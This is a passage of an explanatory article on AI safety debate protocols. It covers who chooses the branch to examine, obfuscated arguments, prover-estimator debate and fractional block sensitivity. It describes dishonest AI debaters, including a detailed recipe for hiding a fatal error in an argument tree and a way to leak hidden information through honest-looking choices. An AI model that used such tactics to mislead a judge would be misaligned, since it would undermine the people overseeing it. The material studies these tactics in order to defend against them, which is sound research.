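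Bob can also point to something the argument leaves out, such as the number 11 in the prime count or the heating bill on Oak Street. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* gives an invented example of how an omitted fact can change the force of a true premise. A person has found $100, and one AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten if that happened. The person may still have to move, but that is now a much weaker reason not to buy the kitten, and the judge can check this with Sally.

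Disagreements about weight are harder to break down. Suppose the debaters now agree that Elm Street costs $50 a month less and that Oak Street is ten minutes closer to the tenant's job, but disagree about which apartment is better. With 40 trips a month, living on Oak Street saves 400 minutes. The tenant would therefore be paying $7.50 for each hour saved, and can say whether that is worth it. But this calculation assumes that only money and time matter. A debater could dispute that too, perhaps because the tenant enjoys the longer walk.

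Some judgments about the weight of evidence may not break down into a few small claims. In Ought's experiment, 12 of the 24 true claims failed, and six of those 12 had ambiguous or indirect evidence. One review described at length the petty cruelties a film's heroine endures. No single sentence said much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole was favorable.

### Carroll's regress

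Defending an inference takes another argument, which has an inference step of its own. Carroll's dialogue shows how this can lead to a regress. The Tortoise accepts A and B but refuses to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has him write C down, and asks why it must accept Z now. Achilles answers that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise treats this as another statement, D, which Achilles also has to write down. By the end of the dialogue they have reached step one thousand and one, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

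Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction, also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, notes that Carroll's piece received no replies in his lifetime, though it is now a classic in the philosophy of logic. Simchen's *Rules and Self-Citation* reads the Tortoise as a skeptic about rules. A common response is that people apply a rule of inference when they reason, and that the trouble begins when Achilles agrees to treat the rule as another premise.

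Debaters can produce a similar regress. In an example from formal logic, Barnes and Christiano describe a debater who has to defend the claim that P implies Q. The debater picks a third statement, R, and makes two claims:

1. R implies that P implies Q.
2. If claim 1 is true, then P implies Q.

Both claims are longer implications than the original. The debater can defend each of them in the same way, to any depth.

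The Tortoise would do badly under the OpenAI rules. It would have to support its objection with at least two claims, and it never gives any reason to doubt that Z follows. Each further objection would also use up a round, and the judge decides when the rounds run out. The judge can see that Z follows from A and B without writing down C. Barnes and Christiano added a score penalty for choosing where the debate goes next, so the Tortoise would lose a few points each time it prolonged the dispute. The regress couldn't start under an agreed aggregation rule, because the Tortoise would have accepted the rule before the debate began.

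These measures guarantee that the debate ends, but not that the verdict is correct. Achilles is defending an inference that almost anyone can see is valid. An honest debater in a physics debate may reach the last round with an equally valid inference that the judge can't follow, and may lose because of it.

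## Who should choose the branch to examine?

A false argument contains a false part, but the debate exposes that part only if somebody chooses to examine it next. In the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, Bob makes that choice every time. Other designs leave the choice to the dishonest debater, a coin toss, the judge or a random draw.

### The critic chooses

A critic who knows where the error is can go straight to it, so the debate needs only as many rounds as the argument has levels. But the critic has to know which part is false at every level.

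A dishonest claimant can make this knowledge hard to get. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* warns that a dishonest debater could break an easy problem into hard subproblems that the honest one can't refute. Suppose Bob knows from a company's tax return that it lost money last year. Alice says it made a profit and breaks her figure down into sales by region, shop and day. Bob is sure that some of these numbers are wrong, but he has never seen the daily sales and can't say which.

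A dishonest critic can stall by rejecting one statement after another until the rounds run out. Irving and colleagues show how to prevent this with an example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. The defender replies that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2. The critic can't then attack the theorem, because calling the lemma the first mistake meant accepting everything before it.

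Under this rule, the judge also has to let one flaw decide the debate, which is unusual. In competitive debating, a team loses credit for every opposing argument it fails to answer, and Irving and colleagues feared that judges would score AI safety debates the same way. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. Irving and colleagues expected that judges might need explicit instructions to decide the debate on the one flaw.

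### The dishonest debater chooses

Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for choosing the branch, so they let the dishonest debater choose "in order to be conservative." The dishonest debater could choose only claims that the honest debater had objected to. In the debate about nine primes, the dishonest debater would have done best to choose its correct claim that there are four primes above 10, but the honest debater had not objected to that claim. Without this restriction the rule would not work, because a dishonest debater could always choose a true subclaim.

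Even with the restriction, the honest debater must be able to win every objection it challenges and every objection of its own that the opponent challenges. Suppose three objections are standing, and the honest debater would win a round about them with probability 95%, 90% and 60%. If the honest debater chose the objection, it would win 95% of the time, and if the objection were drawn at random, it would win about 82% of the time. When the dishonest debater chooses, it picks the third objection, so the honest debater wins only 60% of the time. That objection may be correct but hard to explain in 250 characters.

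An honest debater can protect itself by raising only objections it can prove and conceding any of its opponent's objections that do no harm. A dishonest debater can make this harder by raising as many objections as will fit, since a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a more than 10% chance of success. The honest debater must then concede each objection or be ready to defend against it, and conceding a false one may damage a sound argument.

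The worst-case rule is useful as a test. If honest debaters win reliably under it, they should also win under a more lenient rule, though losing under it doesn't show that they would lose under the lenient one. But developers could not use the worst-case rule to train AI systems, because it requires knowing in advance which debater is dishonest. The OpenAI team knew this because one debater had the job of defending the wrong answer. In training, the purpose of the debate is to find out which debater is dishonest.

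### A coin toss chooses

Barnes and Christiano suggested tossing a coin to choose between the two debaters' proposals, which doesn't require anyone to know who is dishonest. In a debate of d rounds, the dishonest debater wins every toss with probability 1/2ᵈ, so the honest debater wins at least one with probability 1 − 1/2ᵈ. That is 87.5% for three rounds and about 97% for five.

Choosing the branch in one round may not be enough for the honest debater, though. Suppose the debaters may propose any subclaim, and each false claim rests on one false part and one true part. If the dishonest debater wins a toss, they can choose the true part for the next round. They can then defend it with true statements in every later round, so winning later tosses no longer helps the honest debater. The honest debater therefore has to win every toss until the judge can see the error.

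If the debaters may propose only points on which they disagree, an honest debater can still be right after losing the toss for who chooses the branch. But a dishonest debater can use its turns to stall, such as by returning to the same question. Barnes and Christiano tried to discourage this by attaching a penalty to the choice. If the judge can't follow the dispute until it has moved down three levels, and it moves down only when the honest debater chooses, the honest debater needs to win three tosses.

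| Rounds | Honest debater controls at least one | At least three | Every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 50.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94.5% | 0.1% |

Extra rounds help a great deal against stalling, but they make things worse if losing one coin toss can send the debate permanently into a true branch. The coin toss therefore needs the same restriction as the worst-case rule, which is that each round must be about something the debaters dispute.

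### The judge chooses

The judge's doubts determine the verdict, so it seems natural to let the judge pick the topic of the next round. The debaters would then spend no time on points the judge already accepts, and a dishonest debater couldn't steer the debate away from an awkward question.

Judges may not doubt the right things. In the vacation debate, nothing about the answer "Bali" would have prompted the judge to ask about passports. A dishonest expert can exploit this by putting the false step in familiar terms and placing it among true steps that sound strange, which the judge will probably ask about instead.

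Researchers have mostly tested a looser arrangement, in which judges question the debaters during an ordinary debate and then decide based on everything they have read. The OpenAI team tried this before writing its rules for zooming. Barnes and colleagues report that the debates didn't work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results. Its 19 participants were at New York University, and 12 of them were undergraduates on the university's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. After each round, the judge could write questions or comments, and decided whether to continue. The study compared these debates with "consultancy," in which the judge questions a single expert who defends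 the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

In a consultancy, only the judge can direct attention to what the expert has left out. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest expert. The researchers expected this problem to get worse with more skillful experts and more evidence. Letting judges decide when to end a debate also caused errors. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they had stopped immediately after changing their minds.

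It is hard to tell from this experiment how much the judges' questions contributed, because it also differed from earlier experiments in two other ways. Those experiments, which used stories from the same collection, had found that debates of one or two rounds didn't help judges. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their better results to longer debates, a wider knowledge gap between debaters and judge, and the judge's freedom to ask questions.

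*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of judges' questions. Language models debated similar stories for three rounds. Some human judges could point to a subproblem or question either debater after each round, while others read a finished transcript. The two groups were equally accurate. This surprised the researchers, because asking questions let judges direct the debate toward what they were most unsure about. Weak debating may explain the result, since the most common reason judges chose the wrong answer was a poor argument from the honest debater, usually with badly chosen quotations.

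Language models acting as judges also benefit more from hearing an opponent than from asking questions themselves. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared consultancy, where the judge questions one AI, with debate, where the judge reads an exchange between two. Judges were more accurate with debate on all nine tasks, which included mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The researchers cautioned that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, except where the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't.

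None of these experiments tested debates decided on a single branch chosen by the judge. But they suggest that judges are worse than an informed opponent at finding what an expert has hidden. It would be safer to let judges say what they doubt and leave the choice of branch to the debaters.

### A random draw chooses

The critic doesn't need to know where the error is to use a random draw, so it still works when the critic is sure a claim is false but can't say why. The dishonest claimant can respond with an argument in which one false subclaim among many is enough to support the wrong conclusion. Suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her claim, and that a majority is enough. If she has misreported one of those 50, she has no majority, but a random draw will probably miss that paper. This is why Li and colleagues let Bob object that a conclusion is too fragile.

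In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Bob draws a subclaim at random, but a dishonest Bob may pick any subclaim he likes. They prove that this does not help him, because Alice wins whatever Bob does if her claim is true and she breaks it down correctly at every level. If her claim is false, Bob can catch her with high probability, whatever she does, by drawing at random over enough repeated debates. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both of them.

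The guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* is weaker. For each dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has a strategy that defeats it, but the right one may depend on hers in a complicated way. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when a debater has one good strategy against every opponent.

### Why not let a person write the questions?

In amplification, a proposal closely related to debate, a person chooses how to break a hard question into subquestions. An AI system answers the subquestions, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI system to give the combined answer directly. Because human time is expensive, they also train models to imitate what the person does.

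In amplification, as Irving and colleagues describe it, an Answerer gives answers, a Questioner writes subquestions, and a Checker combines the results. The Answerer resembles a debater and the Checker resembles the judge. In a debate, the opponent does the Questioner's job, but it learns by trying to win, while the Questioner learns by copying human questions. If Alice tells a lie that no person would think to ask about, a Questioner that imitates people won't ask about it either, but an opponent in training will earn a reward for finding the question.

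The difference is largest when there are many possible questions and few of them matter. Suppose a person is choosing among 1,000 vacation destinations and can compare any two. In a debate, Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Two statements are enough, because Bob has already searched the alternatives. In amplification, the person can split the list in half, ask for the best destination in each half and compare the two answers. Repeating this within each half produces a tree of questions about ten levels deep.

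Letting a debater choose the branch makes debate less dependent on human ingenuity. Irving and colleagues point out that debate assumes lying is harder than refuting a lie, while ordinary amplification assumes lying is harder than questioning a lie when a person has to come up with the questions. They add that amplification could match debate if developers trained the Questioner as an adversary, rewarding it for exposing inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. The advantage therefore comes from having an adversary choose the questions, and a debate in which the judge chose every branch would lose much of it.

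### Choosing what the judge sees

Whoever chooses the branch also decides what the judge learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a debater can use this freedom for its own purposes while saying only true things and helping the judge reach the correct verdict.

Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Suppose the bridge has both corroded cables and an undersized beam, either of which makes it unsafe. A round about the cables suggests poor maintenance, while a round about the beam suggests a design fault. A debater who wants people to believe that the owners neglected maintenance can therefore choose to argue about the cables. The verdict is the same either way, but the choice may affect whom the judge blames.

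A second example shows how a choice among correct answers can carry information. A program has to find any marked entry in a list. One half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other, and the hidden fact is which half has more. If the program checks entries at random and returns the first marked one it finds, that entry will come from the fuller half three times out of four. The answer is always correct, and it is also evidence of which half is fuller. A program that already had this information could send a stronger signal by searching one half more often.

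Holland and colleagues then prove a result about the 2023 debate protocol, in which Alice states a probability at each step. Suppose she shifts every probability slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. A small enough shift has little effect on her chance of winning against an honest opponent, but the information she reveals still grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, until it levels off. The result does not directly cover the choice of branches, but the list example suggests that a similar signal could pass through that choice.

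A critic who selects the branch can favor some subclaims over others in every round. A random draw that neither debater controlled would prevent this, though the claimant would still decide which true subclaims to offer. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob makes the draw himself, so he could still favor some subclaims.

Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy for biased probabilities, in which Bob may object to a persistent shift across several rounds as well as to a large error in one. They prove that, with this check, an unbiased Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose shift is large enough for the check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Checking more rounds together exposes smaller shifts but gives the judge more to verify.

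## What if neither debater knows where the error is?

In the tax-return example, Bob knows that the company lost money but can't say which of Alice's sales figures is false. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in December 2020. In their debates about physics puzzles, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

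An obfuscated argument has many steps, and a few false ones are enough to invalidate it. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are false. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct.

Irving and others had warned years earlier that perfect play in a debate might take more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano added that people can exploit this in ordinary language, with arguments that look much like honest ones, but they had no fix for the problem.

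### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is composite without finding its factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a certain test reports that the number is composite. Two claims support this: a lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right about composites. The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X, and makes two claims of their own:

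1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but the dishonest debater has chosen X so that, as far as either side can tell, both are equally likely to be true. An honest debater who could reliably name a false claim could also factor the number. Each correct answer would halve the range that contains a factor, and about 1,024 answers would be enough to find it. RSA encryption depends on such numbers being hard to factor, and no efficient method is known.

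In the prime-counting debate, Bob could trace the error into smaller and smaller ranges because he knew the correct count for every range. Here he knows only that a factor exists. If he picks halves at random, the debate ends at a single number that has around a one in 2¹⁰²⁴ chance of being the factor. The judge divides by it, almost certainly finds a remainder, and rules for the dishonest debater.

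The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and say that one of the two claims about the primality test must be false, though they can't tell which. If the debaters keep splitting either argument, they reach a step that one side calls correct and the other calls probably correct. Such a step is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one, so a judge would have to check a great many steps to tell the arguments apart. If that much checking were possible, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and have a trained model check them.

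Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. They worried more about arguments without such a difference, and noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

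### A recipe for hiding an error

In their general method, a debater who has to defend an answer looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each point the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

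Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then defends F with two claims, "A" and "A implies F." In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So exactly one of the debater's claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false.

The debater next picks B and C, each also as likely to be true as false, and uses B to defend the first claim and C to defend the second. This gives four leaves, and again exactly one is false.

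| A | B | C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | B implies A |
| False | False | Either | If B implies A, then A |
| True | Either | True | C implies that A implies F |
| True | Either | False | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter. Another level of splitting gives eight leaves, and the chance that any given leaf is false falls to one in eight. After ten levels the chance is one in 1,024, and after twenty it is less than one in a million. The dishonest debater never needs to know whether A, B or C is true, and the method works best if nobody knows.

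Admitting uncertainty can make the honest debater lose the final round. Suppose a leaf has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater will look more accurate whenever the leaf is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced winning and losing with a score that penalizes misplaced confidence. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 points more than the honest one when the leaf is true and 5.3 points less when it is false, so the honest debater comes out ahead by about 0.09 points on average. If the leaf has only a one-in-a-million chance of being false, and the dishonest debater understates that chance by the same factor of 200, that average lead shrinks to about four millionths of a point.

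In the logic example, the honest debater also knows that "A" and "A implies F" can't both be true, though each is 50% likely to be true. Separate probabilities leave this out, but Barnes and Christiano let debaters state the probability of a later claim assuming the earlier ones hold. The honest debater can then give A a probability of 50%, and "A implies F" a probability of 0% if A is true. This expresses the objection accurately but does not reveal which claim is false.

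### Physics arguments with no visible flaw

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. They published argument trees for three of these questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At every early branch point it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they knew of no easier way to find it than checking every node.

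The honest arguments they published for comparison were hardly simpler. The tree already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement between the debaters at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers considered probably unreasonable. Small doubts add up, because if each of 30 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%.

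Another honest argument, for a puzzle called "Three bergs," had more than 20 nodes but had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of the nodes, because they had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available to support it. Fixing this would have meant rebuilding that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

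An expert can't reliably expose an obfuscated argument by showing that nobody would really reach the conclusion that way, because honest experts often don't present their own reasoning either. A physicist may see an answer quickly by using concepts learned over years of solving problems. To convince a layperson, the physicist has to justify those concepts or do without them, and either makes the argument longer. Barnes and Christiano thought that there are far more cases where experts can justifiably be 90% confident than cases where they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that shows a layperson this confidence is justified.

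The debaters could also debate whether an argument is obfuscated. However, an expert's suspicion may be just a feeling that this way of setting up the problem will get messy. That feeling can be good evidence, but the expert may have no way to convey it to the judge.

The evidence for this is weaker than the examples suggest. The team had not systematically given the trees to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws, so the claim that neither debater can locate the error rests largely on the participants' judgment. The tactic also appeared in free-form debates, but it was less clear how much it helped there, since a dishonest debater had easier ways to confuse matters.

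### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could go beyond PSPACE, because cross-examination extends the 2018 result to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano hoped that a capable model without such power would have some compact way of understanding a huge argument and could unpack whichever part the judge needed to see.

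Obfuscated arguments undermine this hope. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. In an MA problem, an untrusted prover writes one proof of polynomial length, and a checker uses polynomial time and random coin tosses to decide whether to accept it. Complexity theorists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

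One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each can quote the other's unsupported statements. The researchers agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough to write out, which again limits it to problems in the complexity class MA.

For larger arguments, a judge needs some reason to think a random search would find a flaw if there were one. The reason must be either that the argument is small compared with the computation spent on training, or that it is robust enough that only many errors together could overturn it. Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions have no argument of either kind. They expected amplification to have the same problem, because a person may break a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

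*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion and requiring the full argument in writing. For example, a debater who has written a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part of it works.

### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first released in June 2025, keeps the recursion but doesn't require the critic to find an error. Instead, Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities to the subclaims made by Alice, the prover, and Alice has to find an error in those probabilities.

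The debate has a fixed number of splits, d, and a parameter ρ (rho) that controls the payments. At the start, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then comes out yes with that probability, and Alice earns a small opening payment of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches her answer. Each round then runs as follows.

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
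2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims, whose answers combine by an agreed aggregation rule.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns these marks into a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. If Alice said "too low," she receives this number minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim. If she said "too high," she receives the reverse, and if she said "about right," nothing. The payment is multiplied by 1/ρᵏ, where k is the number of splits left, counting this one. Bob's payoff is always the opposite of hers.
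5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

After the last split, the judge rules on the remaining claim. Alice is rewarded in the same way for the gap between the ruling and Bob's probability, this time at full weight. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for this claim, so Alice can't adapt it to the course of the debate.

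The payment in step 4 tests whether Bob is consistent. If he says that a claim is probably false but that its supporting subclaims are almost certainly all true, Alice can profit from the mismatch.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true. One is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the one. Every draw contains one false subclaim, which agrees with his 0, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency test. Bob has given each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, and Alice picks one for the judge to rule on. If she said 90% was too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. Saying it was too high also averages zero. She gets no opening payment either, because Bob's draw never comes out as yes. If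 Bob had been required to name the false subclaim, she would have won nine debates out of ten.

Bob needs to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because ten independent subclaims at 90% each would all be true 35% of the time. That 35% would contradict his probability of 0, and Alice could profit by betting against it.

### Why the argument has to be stable

Suppose instead that all ten subclaims are true and Bob is the liar. He can give the same probabilities as before. They are still consistent with each other, so Alice can catch him only when the judge confirms a subclaim to which he gave 90%, which earns her 0.1. If Bob had told the truth, she would have received the opening payment, which is 1/ρ² for one split. With ρ = 2 that is 0.25, so lying saves Bob 0.15. He was completely wrong about the main claim, but he divided his error among the subclaims, so each was off by only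 ten percentage points. With a thousand subclaims, each would be off by a tenth of a percentage point.

The protocol therefore works for honest arguments only if they are stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls a breakdown ρ-stable if errors grow by at most a factor of ρ from one level to the next. That means if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the larger claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are combined.

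In the earlier example, 60 of 90 studies found a drug effective. To consistently deny that a majority did, Bob must say that 15 of the 60 are wrong. If he spreads his doubts evenly, he gives each of the 60 a 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice earns 0.25 when the judge confirms one. This argument is ρ-stable with ρ = 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct needs ρ = 10.

Setting ρ high enough to cover long chains would make the opening reward tiny. If ρ equals the number of subclaims, an honest Alice's advantage is no larger than what Bob would get by picking subclaims at random. Prover-estimator debate saves effort only when ρ is well below that number.

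### What the theorem promises

The main theorem covers both an honest Alice and a dishonest one. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however powerful. Bob may lie for several rounds, but eventually either he or the judge must tell the truth. Because the payments grow each round, Alice then earns enough to make up for her earlier losses.

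Under the theorem, Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average payoff to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and full of subclaims nobody can answer. Bob's probabilities can be wrong, as long as Alice can't tell in which direction.

The proof constructs these probabilities by starting with equal ones and correcting them each time Alice could detect a difference from the truth. Bob needs only a limited number of corrections, but nobody can carry out this procedure because every correction requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob of moderate size exists, but not whether training would find him. His size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice can't obtain stability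 by offering dozens of pieces of evidence at once.

The paper uses this theorem to derive a result about training. If all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions have stable arguments that Alice can answer, then at equilibrium she is right on more than 1 − 5ε of the questions. When ε is 1%, that is over 95%, but with ρ = 4 and five splits, only about one question in 410,000 can lack such an argument.

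The guarantee applies to averages over many questions, so a judge can't determine the correct answer from a single debate. In the equilibrium, Bob responds to a strategy that Alice has already fixed, so the paper suggests that developers update Bob several times for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues later designed their protocol to remove both limits.

The 2025 version of the proof defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as co-authors on the July 2026 revision.

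### Barnes's objection and the replies

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarized the protocol for other researchers, and Barnes replied in the discussion below it. The mathematics impressed her, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading."

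Jacob Pfau, a collaborator of Irving's, asked why, since the protocol stops dishonest debaters from profiting by obfuscation. Barnes answered that she had never thought this was the difficult part, because a judge can always stop obfuscation by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The 2020 problem was how to stop obfuscation while still accepting honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had given.

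The paper largely concedes this point. When a true claim is supported only by unstable arguments, the protocol rejects those arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones. This still improves training because a model is no longer rewarded for learning to obfuscate. But a model that knows the answer to a physics puzzle gets little reward for being right if it can defend the answer only with a long chain of steps.

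Much therefore depends on how often stable arguments exist. Barnes acknowledged that her debaters might have used the wrong tactics in 2020 and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that the recipe for obfuscating any claim would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof, based on the original definition of stability, that a stable argument always exists if there is enough independent evidence for the claims at the bottom of the argument. They did not know how often people can find such evidence, or whether a judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent.

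Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. The dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

Irving added that stable arguments are useful only if Alice can answer the subclaims. Otherwise she could rewrite a problem mathematically so that it has plenty of independent evidence that no one can compute. The protocol also assumes that Bob knows what Alice knows. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger.

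Barnes suggested another possible approach, a protocol that detects when debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about a primality test is right, but they have no intuition for which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. A protocol that could detect this difference would let judges trust some long, fragile arguments as well.

Irving agreed with her overall assessment and hoped for more experiments with people. He thought most studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted new studies to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

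## How often does a sampled branch expose the error?

When Bob knows that a conclusion is false but not which subclaims are false, he can draw one at random. His chance of drawing a false one depends on how many false subclaims Alice needed to reach her conclusion. Li and colleagues based their October 2026 protocol on this number. Bob calculates it before he draws, and Alice loses if she could have reached her conclusion with too few false subclaims.

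Under the majority rule for published papers, a claim is true if more than half of the papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of finding one she got wrong. He ignores the 33 papers that Alice says don't support the claim, because a mistake there would only strengthen her conclusion.

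If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error is enough to make her answer wrong, and Bob's chance of sampling that error falls to 1 in 50. If the rule requires all 99 papers to support the claim, his chance is 1 in 99.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ (rho), is one divided by this chance. It is 66/17, or about 3.9, when Alice claims 66 papers, and 50 when she claims 50. If the conclusion requires every subclaim to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims. A high ρ means that a few errors can overturn the conclusion, and a random draw would probably miss them.

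Other rules can be modeled as a game of hide-and-seek. Alice chooses which subclaims to lie about, and her lies must change the conclusion. Bob then draws one subclaim. If both choose their probabilities optimally, Bob finds a lie with probability 1/ρ.

To calculate ρ, call a set B of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would change the conclusion. Give each sensitive block a weight w_B. Then ρ is the solution to a linear program:

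The linear program maximizes the sum of the block weights w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

These weights describe Alice's side of the game. Divided by their total, they are her best odds for choosing which set of lies to tell. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same solution, and here the dual gives Bob's side:

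We choose a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 for each subclaim i to minimize the sum of all the weights, subject to the weights in every sensitive block B adding up to at least 1.

Bob draws subclaim i with probability equal to its weight tᵢ divided by the total weight. With 66 claimed papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, so the weights of any 17 papers add up to 1, and the total weight is 66/17.

The weights can differ. Suppose the rule also requires the list of 99 papers to be complete. One lie about the list would be enough to produce a false conclusion, so that subclaim gets a weight of 1, while each of the 66 papers keeps its weight of 1/17. The weights now total 83/17, or about 4.9. Bob checks the list with probability 17/83, about 20%, and he has the same chance of checking one of 17 misreported papers. If he drew evenly from the 67 subclaims, he would catch a lie about the list only 1.5% of the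 time.

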